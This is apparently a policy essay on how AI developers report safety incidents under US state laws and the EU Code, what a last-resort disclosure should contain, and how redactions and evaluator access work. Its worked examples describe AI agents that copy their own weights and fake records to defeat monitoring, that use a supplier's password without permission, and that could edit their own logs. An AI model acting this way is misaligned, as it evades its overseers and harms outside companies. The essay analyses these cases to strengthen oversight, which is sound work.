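In the American states, copying the weights doesn't by itself require a report, because it has injured no one, but the deception probably does. The agent faked a record to defeat its developer's monitoring, and nobody was testing it for deception at the time. The company could dispute whether this shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, but if the model is good at hacking, the increase is hard to deny, because a copy is outside the company's control.

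By noon the team has enough evidence for a reasonable belief. The reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on Thursday 4 March. If the company has signed the Code and deployed the model in the EU, its report to the AI Office is due around Saturday 6 March. California's is due on Tuesday 16 March. Under the voluntary timetable for the supplier incident, the chief operating officer has until 8 March to decide and the board's safety committee has until 15 March. The New York and Illinois deadlines, and the EU deadline if it applies, fall before 8 March, so a company that followed only the voluntary timetable would miss them.

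### An agent that uses a supplier's password

None of the three states requires a report about the agent that moved its developer's order up a supplier's queue. The agent entered another company's system without permission or human oversight, which is arguably a cyberattack. But it injured nobody, and delaying two customers' orders caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It also didn't deceive its developer, because its log recorded everything it did.

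In Europe, the duty to report depends on whether the developer has also deployed the model there and whether entering one scheduling system counts as a *serious* cybersecurity breach. The state AI laws require reports only to government, so they create no duty to warn a victim. But they leave other duties in place, and contracts or other laws may require the developer to tell the supplier.

The supplier still needs to change the password. Here, the developer's own policy does the work that the reporting laws don't do.

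### What the laws leave to the company

American state laws require an AI company to report a near miss, meaning an event that hurt nobody, only if a model deceived its developer. The company would not have to report an agent that got into a power company's control system and left without changing anything, even if the agent could have blacked out a city.

**Disputed test results.** When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but it doesn't have to mention that two of its researchers rejected the conclusion. Deception that occurs in a test designed to bring it out is also exempt from incident reporting. This exemption is reasonable because without it, a developer might have to file a report every time such a test worked. But a model deceiving its testers in 30 runs out of 100 is a serious warning sign, and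 none of the state laws treats it as an incident.

**Models used only inside the company.** A developer that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a safety report on it. A large developer must instead send California and New York a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The company can choose a different reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the state's new office must agree to the change. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an amendment to SB 53 removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The company chooses what to put in the summary, and if it has never assessed whether its AI purchasing agent might break into suppliers' systems, that risk won't be included.

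None of the four regimes requires a company to report that its safety team and executives disagree. Executives can tell the state that a risk is low even if the head of safety thinks it is high, as long as the statement is reasonable and made in good faith.

The state laws help indirectly, because a large developer must follow its own published safety framework. If a company promises in its framework that the board will hear any objection from the head of safety within ten days, and the board never hears one that was raised, the company has broken the law. But a company commits to very little by writing only that staff "may" consult the board, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

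From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the framework and transparency rules. The auditor can see unredacted material, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The published report could reveal that a company had ignored its own escalation procedure. But the required audit doesn't directly cover the incident-reporting duty, which is in a different section of the Act.

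### When waiting breaks the law

The last-resort condition gives a company time to solve a problem before anyone tells outsiders. Once a reporting duty applies, the company can continue its internal investigation but can't wait for the result before reporting. In the example of the faked log, if the board told the safety team to try every internal channel first, the company would miss the deadlines in New York and Illinois.

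Reporting this early is practical because the state laws require little in the first report, and the developer can amend it later. The company could say on Thursday that it doesn't yet know why the agent copied itself.

The duty to report belongs to the company, so an engineer who stays silent doesn't violate it. Colleagues can reasonably disagree about how dangerous the agent is, but once the company misses the reporting deadline, the engineer can point to a breach of the law. The breach also gives more employees legal protection. The public can report through the state channels too, but officials have to review only the reports from developers.

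A company that is unsure whether an event must be reported should report it. The good-faith exception in the state laws covers misleading statements but not missed reports, so a company that sincerely but wrongly decides that nothing reportable happened may still face a penalty. An unnecessary report, by contrast, takes some staff time and normally stays out of public view. The simplest way to get doubtful cases reported is to let the head of safety file a report without the executives' approval, so that an argument over the definition can't delay it.

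### The case for voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less about safety if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a developer wants to warn other companies that an agent tricked the developer's monitoring software in a minor way. If a regulator could use that warning to prove that the developer had "discovered" an incident, the developer's lawyers might tell the safety team not to send it. The Forum therefore wants clearer legal protection for sharing and assurance that joining a sharing group won't trigger reporting duties. It also wants deadlines that allow thorough analysis, and a role for developers in defining what they must report.

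Its argument about deadlines is weak against the American laws, which don't require a full analysis within 72 hours. In Europe, companies are expected to identify the root cause, but they have up to 60 days after resolving an incident to send the final report. The argument about liability is stronger, because a company can avoid that risk entirely by saying nothing.

The Forum says its members' first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, though its brief gives no examples. So far, six member companies have shared information with one another, and the Forum is still exploring how to include governments. A warning shared only with other developers doesn't help a supplier whose password an agent has stolen.

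Lawmakers in California and New York decided that voluntary reporting was not enough. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker warned more bluntly that without rules a few companies could "evade accountability". Voluntary sharing also requires the agreement of executives who may themselves be stalling.

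The two sides are partly arguing about different events. A legal duty makes most sense for serious harm and for models that deceive their developers, while voluntary sharing can cover small anomalies that would overwhelm a regulator. Their actual disagreement is over serious near misses, like the agent in the power company's control system, because a regulator would want to know about them and a company might prefer to keep quiet.

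Limited legal protection could make companies more willing to share these warnings. A regulator could not use a shared warning as evidence when seeking a fine, but it could still prove a violation from the agent's logs, and the company would still have to report any incident that met the legal definition. Without those limits, a company could tell its competitors about a reportable incident and then claim protection for not telling the government.

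## What should a disclosure contain?

On 17 March, under the timetable in the supplier example, the head of safety sends the independent evaluator a report that the company should already have sent. The report needs more than the agent's log, which would show that the agent used a supplier's password, but not whether it would do so again, whether the company runs other agents like it, or why nobody has made a decision. California, the European Union, several security organisations and METR have each listed what outsiders need to know about a problem with an AI system. These lists cover most of what the report needs, but include very little about how a company made a decision or failed to make one.

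### What the existing templates cover

California law requires only four items on the state's form for reporting critical safety incidents: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require fields for the model's name or evidence. This lets developers report quickly, but officials may have to write back for nearly everything they need to judge the danger.

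The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists nine items for a company to report about a serious incident. The first report covers seven: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, a description of the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to the authorities. The final report adds the root cause and any related pattern, such as earlier near misses. The company has to state in the report which items it doesn't yet know, so that officials don't take missing information to mean there was no problem. In November 2025 the European Commission published a form with matching fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

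*Reporting Template* (2025), the Commission's draft form for "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring, also has a useful field where a company that concludes an incident isn't reportable must explain why.

Forms for reporting AI flaws are meant mostly for outsiders who find a fault in a product. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted more detail. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the location and how the person accessed the model (for example, through a website or another company's product). Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

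METR has published two relevant posts. *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, from June 2025, describes areas for openness about risk and technical questions a developer could answer, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It covers frontier risk generally, so a company could use it before anything has gone wrong. The second post, from July 2026, followed the Hugging Face break-in and covers what an outside investigation of a misbehaving agent should find out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports two groups of questions. The first is about what the agent did, including whether it deceived people, whether several copies of the model worked together, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The second is about the cause, including whether particular training runs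 rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

The table compares the two legal templates with METR's questions as The Decoder reports them.

| Subject | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | METR, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Short, plain statement | Chain of events | The agent's actions and how its reasoning developed |
| When | Date | Start and end dates | Not listed |
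| Which system | Only whether it was in internal use | The model involved | All models involved, and the conditions |
| Who was harmed | No separate field | The harm and its victims | Not listed |
| Evidence | None | Description of available material, then relevant inputs and outputs | Full transcripts or environments, and the ability to rerun the models |
| Safeguards | None | Any that failed (final report) | Which were active |
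| Cause | None | Root cause (final report) | Origins in training |
| Response | None | Steps taken or planned | Whether planned fixes address the cause |
| What the recipient should do | None | Recommendations to authorities | Not listed |
| Internal decisions and who disagreed | None | None | Not listed |

Only the account of what happened appears in all three. The system, the evidence, the cause and the response each appear in some form in two or more. None includes the company's internal argument, although METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, which could reveal it.

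Other documents come closer. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report on their review procedures, including cases in which these "were not effective or were not adopted". The EU Code requires a company releasing a model to tell the AI Office how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. But the company doesn't have to mention that its own head of safety objected. The Code lists the freedom to challenge decisions about risk as a sign of a healthy company, but it has no rule for passing a challenge on to the AI Office.

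The omission makes sense for an ordinary incident report, which a company sends after settling on an account of events, but a last-resort disclosure is necessary because the company hasn't reached one.

### The system and the evidence

A disclosure should begin with the system: the model and version, the tools and permissions it had, who uses it, and which outside organisations it can reach. Suppose the developer runs five purchasing agents on the same model, and the safety team has cut off only the one that entered the supplier's system. A report that mentions only that agent would make the danger seem over, even though the other four are still dealing with suppliers.

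The next part describes what the agent did, separately from what people think it means. For example, "The agent entered the password at 14:10" is an observation, but "The agent was willing to break the rules to meet its deadline" is an interpretation, and the evaluator may interpret the same log differently.

The disclosure should also tell the evaluator which machine recorded the log and whether the agent had access to that machine. AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, according to an October 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates*, so a clean entry proves very little if the agent could edit its log.

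A striking excerpt can mislead even if it is genuine. In their reports on new models, signatories of the EU Code provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any runs that shaped their view of the risk. The head of safety can similarly attach the full log of the break-in and 20 ordinary purchasing runs picked at random. The evaluator can then see whether the agent often looks for passwords or did it once.

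A disclosure should never include child sexual abuse material as evidence. Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing or submitting such material, including synthetic images, can be illegal. A person who finds that a model produces it should contact the proper authority for instructions.

### How sure the discloser is

Suppose the safety team rebuilds the task in an isolated copy of the supplier's system, leaves a dummy password in an old email, and runs the agent 20 times. The agent uses the password in 7 runs (35%). The head of safety can be confident that the behaviour was not a one-off, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57% (a 95% confidence interval).

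A disclosure should give a separate level of confidence for each important claim. The head of safety might be nearly certain that the agent used the password, fairly sure that it would do so again, and much less sure about the other four agents, which nobody has tested. Saying this is more useful to a recipient than "we are highly confident", which could refer to the log, the test or the head of safety's fears about the other agents.

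It should also state what would change the discloser's mind. The EU Code similarly requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The head of safety might be persuaded by a test run after a fix. If the agent never used the password in 60 runs, its true rate of doing so would probably be below 5%. Naming that test in advance gives the company a way to end the dispute and makes it harder for either side to keep demanding more evidence.

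### Who could be harmed, and how soon

The experts Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted reports to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. In the supplier case, two customers may have received their parts late, and the supplier's staff had an outsider in their system. The risk to society is that agents could do the same to many companies before anyone notices.

A rough estimate of how often break-ins would happen helps with timing. Suppose the four remaining agents handle 30 late orders a week, one order in 50 has a password somewhere in its email thread, and the agents use a password they find 35% of the time. The expected number of break-ins is 30 × 0.02 × 0.35, or 0.21 a week, which is about one every five weeks. The test's margin of error alone gives a range from about one every three weeks to one every nine.

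If the figure of one in 50 is a guess, the disclosure should label it as one. Even a guess is enough for a recipient to see that a reply next month might be too late, but that the company does not need to shut down its data centres immediately.

### The record of escalation

Unlike an ordinary incident report, a last-resort disclosure needs a history of the company's meetings, because the recipient has to judge whether the discloser gave the company a fair chance to act and what the company did with that chance.

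For each step, the record should give the date, the people responsible by job title, the evidence they had, what they decided, and their reasons in their own words. If they gave no reason, the record should note that. The evidence matters because an executive who rejected a report on 8 March may not have seen a test that finished on 12 March. The record also helps the recipient decide whom to contact. If the chief operating officer has refused to act but the board has never heard about the agent, a letter to the board might solve the problem without publicity.

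Much of the material for a disclosure should already exist. At large developers, the monthly updates and quarterly reports that California requires can serve as dated evidence. But people should start keeping the record when they first file the report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission wants companies to track information before a serious incident occurs because that information is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time anyone needs it. The same is true of decisions made in chat messages.

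Managers will object that they can't discuss anything candidly if their words may later reach a regulator, and the company's lawyers will worry about lawsuits. The Commission holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, and it wouldn't bind an American court. The company can reduce these risks by recording decisions and reasons rather than whole conversations, and by noting that a lawyer gave advice without saying what it was. It should also let the people who made each decision check the entry and add to it, which protects them from an unfair summary by an angry colleague.

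### Dissent

The disclosure should state who disagrees, about what, and on what evidence each side relies. The head of safety has to include the best case against their own view, preferably in a note by the person who holds the opposing view.

Someone who is told only that there is a "disagreement" can't tell what kind of help the company needs. Suppose the head of purchasing thinks the agent used the password because its instructions told it to get the parts "by any available route", and that new instructions have fixed the problem. The evaluator can test this by running the agent with both sets of instructions. If the head of purchasing instead accepted that there would be a break-in every five weeks but thought this tolerable, no test could settle the dispute. The board or a regulator would have to decide, and the evaluator could help most by giving them a better estimate of the risk.

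Dissent can also mislead, because almost every difficult decision has an opponent. One objection among 50 experts shouldn't alarm anyone by itself. The disclosure should therefore include how many people object, out of how many, and what their expertise is. For example, it might report that two of the five safety researchers who read the log agree with the head of purchasing. In a small team a job title identifies a person, so dissenters should choose whether to be mentioned in any version shared beyond a confidential recipient.

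### Measures, omissions and requests

The list of measures already taken should include what each one leaves undone. Cutting off one agent, for example, doesn't change the model that the other four run on.

The disclosure should then state what it leaves out, why, and whether the missing material would affect the conclusion. Such a statement tells readers much more than blacked-out text alone. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

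Finally, the disclosure should include a specific request and a date. A busy official can file a letter that says only "We wanted you to be aware" without acting on it. The discloser should also list everyone else who has the information. Recipients consulted by Longpre and colleagues said that, to prioritize reports, they need to know whether the person reporting a problem has gone public or soon will. But only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for this.

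All this could take days to write, and a long form can discourage people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues' form has up to 30 fields but requires only six. A last-resort disclosure can also require only the essentials at first. If the head of safety had only an hour, the most important things to include would be the system's name, what it did, who is in danger, the deadline the company missed, and the request. The test results and the full record could follow.

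### Four versions of one disclosure

The form by Longpre and colleagues also lets a person send one standard report to many recipients, which saves time for an outsider who has found the same flaw in several companies' models. The supplier case needs different versions because the full file contains information that some recipients can't use or shouldn't have. The versions can differ in length, but they should share a case number and the same basic facts so that they don't contradict each other.

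The head of security writes to the supplier first, on 3 March:

> On Thursday 25 February, between 14:10 and 14:26, one of our AI purchasing agents logged in to your scheduling system without permission, using your production planner's password, which it had found in an old email thread. It moved our order ahead of two other customers' orders. Please change the password now, close any open sessions and restore the queue. Please also change any other password your staff have ever emailed to us. We found no other changes in our log, but we can't see your records, so please check them for those 16 minutes. We discovered this on Monday and cut the agent off from outside systems the same day. We don't yet know why it happened. I can send you the log entries today, and you can reach me at any hour on the number below.

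This version gives exact times and identifies an account, which the supplier needs to search its records. It leaves out the model's version and the argument inside the company because neither would help the supplier change a password. As of 3 March, the company also hasn't missed a deadline. If the company later decides to keep using similar agents with this supplier, it should write again, because the supplier may want to refuse.

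Two weeks later, the head of safety writes to the evaluator:

> Our safety committee had until 15 March to decide what to do about the agent in this case, but it has not met because its chair could not find a date, so I am sending you the file. The agent runs on version 4.2 of our internal model, as do four other agents that still deal with 11 suppliers. In 20 test runs, the first agent used a dummy password seven times. I think the other four would do the same, but we have not tested them. On 1 March, the safety team filed its report and cut off the first agent. On 3 March, we warned the supplier, which changed the password. On 8 March, I asked the chief operating officer to stop the other four agents and was told that the company would revisit the matter after its contract talks. The head of purchasing believes that new instructions have fixed the problem, and two of our five safety researchers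 agree. I attach her note. I would accept that she is right if the agent did not use the password in 60 runs with the new instructions. I also attach the full log, all the test runs and 20 ordinary runs picked at random. A separate machine recorded the log, and the agent could not edit it. I have removed the supplier's prices, which do not affect any of this. Could you test both sets of instructions by 26 March? No one outside the company except the supplier has heard about this.

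The evaluator gets the most evidence because its job is to find out who is right. How much access it should have is debatable. Kolt and colleagues would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with independent experts, but give only governments the details of how a developer trains its models. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and search the training data, since otherwise they may never find the cause. An evaluator bound by confidentiality could do this on the developer's computers, which would address most of the concern about leaks.

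Suppose the evaluator finds that the agent uses the password in 13 of 40 runs with the old instructions and 9 of 40 with the new ones. The company still hasn't decided by 31 March, so the evaluator writes to the regulator:

> The developer's policy requires us to report to you any serious safety problem that it has not decided how to handle. The safety team reported this one on 1 March, and the developer has still not decided. In February an AI agent entered a supplier's computer system without permission and changed the order of its deliveries. Nobody was hurt, and the supplier has changed the password. Four similar agents still deal with 11 suppliers. Some managers think new instructions have solved the problem, but in our tests the agent still used a password without permission in 9 of 40 runs. Based on the developer's figures for late orders, which we did not check, we would expect another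 break-in about every seven weeks. On 8 March the head of safety asked the developer to stop the four agents. The head of purchasing disagreed, the chief operating officer postponed the decision, and the board's safety committee has not met. We do not believe that the law required the developer to report this incident. We ask you to write to the board by 7 April, request a dated decision, and tell the developer to keep its logs. We can show you the evidence and name the supplier if you need it.

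The regulator may have no one who can read an agent's log, so the evaluator gives the results and offers to provide the evidence. The escalation record takes up more of this letter because the regulator's most useful power is over the company's behaviour. The evaluator also volunteers that the company may have broken no law, because an official who didn't know this could waste a week looking for a violation or start an enforcement case that fails.

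Suppose the board's safety committee finally meets on 12 April and cuts off all five agents. Two days later the company tells the public:

> In February one of our AI agents found a supplier's password in an email. It used the password without permission and moved our order ahead of two other companies' orders. We warned the supplier two days after we found out. On 8 March our head of safety asked us to stop four other agents that run on the same model, but they kept working until 12 April. Other managers believed that new instructions had fixed the problem, but an independent evaluator found that the agent still used the password in 9 of 40 tests. Our own rules required a decision by 15 March, so we were four weeks late. We have now cut all five agents off from suppliers' systems. We searched their logs from November onwards and found no other break-ins, but some of the logs are incomplete.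 If our agents have dealt with your company, please check for logins you don't recognise and contact us. We have left out the supplier's name at its request.

The public version comes last because most readers can't do anything about the agents, and the supplier's password had to be changed before anyone wrote about it. The request to other companies is its most useful sentence, because they may have been victims without knowing it. The public version still includes the missed deadline and the disagreement, since customers and investors need both to judge whether the company's safety rules have any effect. The head of safety should agree to being mentioned before publication.

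### A version that tells the public almost nothing

The company's press office might prefer this:

> We recently found a medium-severity issue in which an internal agent's tool-calling loop reused a cached credential. After a thorough review, we are confident that customers were not at risk.

A disclosure should state the danger plainly. If it describes an incident only in technical terms, every phrase might be defensible, but a reader couldn't tell that an AI system had broken into another company. "Reused a cached credential" is accurate enough for an engineer, but it doesn't explain what could go wrong or for whom, and a longer technical annex would not fix that.

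Readers can't tell how serious a "medium" incident is without knowing the scale. A company could reserve "high" for incidents that meet California's definition of catastrophic risk and rate one that caused $900 million in damage as "medium". The press office should explain the scale's levels or, preferably, describe the harm instead of using the label.

"Thorough" is a conclusion without evidence, since the review might have covered five months of complete logs or one afternoon's. Readers need to know who did the review, what they examined and what they couldn't see, especially if they concluded that nothing else happened.

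"We are confident" is also untrue of the head of safety, who had spent five weeks trying to stop the other agents. A company can express confidence honestly by naming who was confident and who was not.

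## How can outsiders be informed without exposing secrets?

The full file on the purchasing agent contains information that the company has good reason not to publish. The log shows how the agent found and used a password, and it includes the supplier's orders and prices. Other documents describe how the company trained the model and what its lawyer advised. The company may mark all of this "confidential", but a leak would hurt different people in each case. An evaluator could also safely read much that the public should not.

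### Five reasons for secrecy

| What the company withholds | Who a public release could hurt | Does the reason hold against a regulator or an evaluator bound to secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous information, such as a working method for getting weapons instructions from a model | Anyone, since criminals could use it | Usually not, but few recipients need the working method itself |
| Security details, such as a live password or a gap in monitoring | The developer and everyone whose systems the weakness exposes | No, if the recipient's own security is good |
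| Trade secrets, such as model architecture (a model's internal design) | The developer, whose rivals could copy it | Weakly against a regulator, more strongly against an evaluator who may later work with a rival |
| Customers' and suppliers' data | The people and businesses it describes | Partly, because the developer may need their consent or have to remove names |
| Legally privileged advice | The developer, if the matter goes to court | Often, because showing the advice to an outsider can end its protection |

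Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The first reason deserves more weight because instructions for misusing a model endanger the public, while a leaked training method mostly costs one company money. Readers can judge a company's secrecy more easily if it says which reason applies. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, records an item that Anthropic explicitly withholds as proprietary to protect its competitive advantage.

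Attorney-client privilege covers what a company and its lawyer tell each other, not the underlying facts, so an executive can't make the agent's log privileged by emailing it to a lawyer.

A recipient's promise of secrecy does little to protect information if someone breaks into its computers, and evaluators are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses.

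To limit the damage from a leak, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers testing an unreleased model see its outputs. Even among themselves, these researchers call the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", so that a careless conversation doesn't reveal whose model it is. An AI company could reasonably ask for precautions like these before sharing files, but it would find it much harder to justify refusing an evaluator who already takes them.

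### Matching the method to the secret

Choosing the right recipient deals with many of these problems. The supplier needs to know which account the agent used, and the public doesn't.

Delaying disclosure works well for secrets that lose their value over time. For example, if an AI agent obtained a supplier's password, the company can explain how it did so once the supplier has changed the password. But a trade secret may stay valuable for years, so a company that promises to explain a problem "when it is safe" may never have to. The company should set a publication deadline at the start, or a slow repair will delay disclosure too.

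A company can also remove some passages and publish the rest. It should mark each gap in place and give the category of secret. A reader who sees "[number of other passwords the agent tried, withheld as a security detail]" knows what is missing and can ask whether it matters. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato publicly listed what the evaluators had redacted: details of a questionnaire, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that the redactions had not affected their conclusions, though readers had to take his word for that.

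An outsider who reads all the evidence can check a claim about a safety problem and publish conclusions without revealing the secrets. This is often the only way to use evidence that the public can't safely see, but readers have to trust the outsider's judgement.

Somebody also has to settle disputes about what to remove, and in court a judge does this. Anthropic (2025) asked a court to let it redact parts of a hearing transcript that revealed the names, sources and contents of its datasets. It had to argue that it had compelling reasons and that nothing less restrictive would work. A judge can read the passage and refuse the request, but an evaluator usually can't overrule the company and can at most complain in public.

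### What happened when METR saw the whole report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the most fully documented example of this method. Anthropic had written a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report, the redacted version it planned to publish, and an internal critique, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

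METR considered how much Anthropic had removed from the report, whether its stated reasons were convincing, whether the redactions were fair given the public interest, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and the status of internal research. They were fairly small, and METR thought them reasonable. However, METR had relied on redacted estimates of how much Opus 4 had improved on an earlier model, so it recommended a public summary. Anthropic then added a description of what it had shown METR, without giving the estimates.

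METR's access also led to a correction. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone who had only the public version would probably not have known to ask about this pressure.

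The arrangement had limits. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list. It wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. Its nondisclosure agreement also let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, though Anthropic changed nothing.

In a later review in March 2026, METR (2026) assessed five redactions in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled each one with a reason, and METR disputed one of the labels. A report with no visible redactions can still depend on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with AI speeding up AI research, drew on an internal Anthropic review and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

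METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, applied the method to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought (the reasoning models write before they answer) and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR would publish but had no editorial control. This arrangement seems to have worked well, since METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from the gaps it noted. The exercise covered four weeks in February and March, and all four companies took part voluntarily.

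### When the redactions remove the evidence

Readers learned less from METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had trouble even describing some of the gaps without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

METR concluded that it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A sceptical economist could therefore read the conclusion but not check the reasoning behind it for mistakes.

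METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup from AI as large, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

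The public sentence was accurate as a best guess but left out the uncertainty. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

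Only someone with the private version could have made this comparison, which is a good reason to let an outsider read both versions. An evaluator who checks only whether each redaction is justified could miss a misleading sentence that contains no redactions.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence. But two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed, one of them said.

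Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can leave the conclusions alone and still decide which facts are confidential.

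Anthropic announced its terms for working with METR on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customers' data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute redactions without revealing the redacted material.

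Evaluators in the middle of Anthropic's three tiers see less than METR but have similar publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, started in the lowest tier, where it needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. That prospect gives a new evaluator reason to work carefully, but also to avoid annoying Anthropic.

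The right to dispute a redaction is useful if METR can say specifically what it disputes. A statement such as "Anthropic removed the figure on which our estimate of the risk depends, and we think it could have published a range" would give readers something to press the company about, while "We disagree with one redaction" would alarm them without informing them. The heavily redacted November assessment doesn't test these terms. It began before the October agreement and was separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted by ETV Bharat.

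In OpenAI's first, smaller arrangement, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its internal agents, according to METR. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

OpenAI let in four more organisations in November. Its terms with one of them, Transluce, improve on Anthropic's by letting a board committee see the unredacted findings, but they are worse in that Transluce can't publish results about internal models.

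### Model architecture

The internal designs of AI models are among companies' most closely guarded secrets, and they may determine whether anyone can monitor a model's reasoning. Since late 2024, many leading models have worked through problems in writing before answering. Monitors can read this chain of thought for signs that an agent is planning something harmful, such as using a stolen password. The Wall Street Journal reports that in the summer of 2026 some AI company staff discussed more opaque models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Three OpenAI researchers, whom the company later dismissed, had raised concerns about such designs.

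If a model does most of its planning without writing it down, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weak evidence that the model behaved well. An evaluator who knows nothing about the model's design may not realise this.

Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR but excluded details of architecture because it considered the risk of a leak high. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that staff can share those details after internal approval. The concern about leaks has some basis, because the key idea behind a design might fit in a few sentences, and an evaluator could pass it to a rival without copying any files.

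Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. McCandlish said that publishing what was driving Anthropic's speedup would help others go faster and increase the risks. A design that hides a model's reasoning could become more dangerous if other companies copied it. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but he was also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

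Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, takes the opposite view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She says AI companies need the detail to copy one another's safety methods, and outside scientists, who don't profit from faster development, need it to form their own views. It also helps readers tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. But someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

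The companies have a strong case against publishing a design, but a much weaker one against letting a single evaluator read it on a company computer. Their own researchers also know the design and change jobs, so the companies already face the risk that someone will take that knowledge elsewhere.

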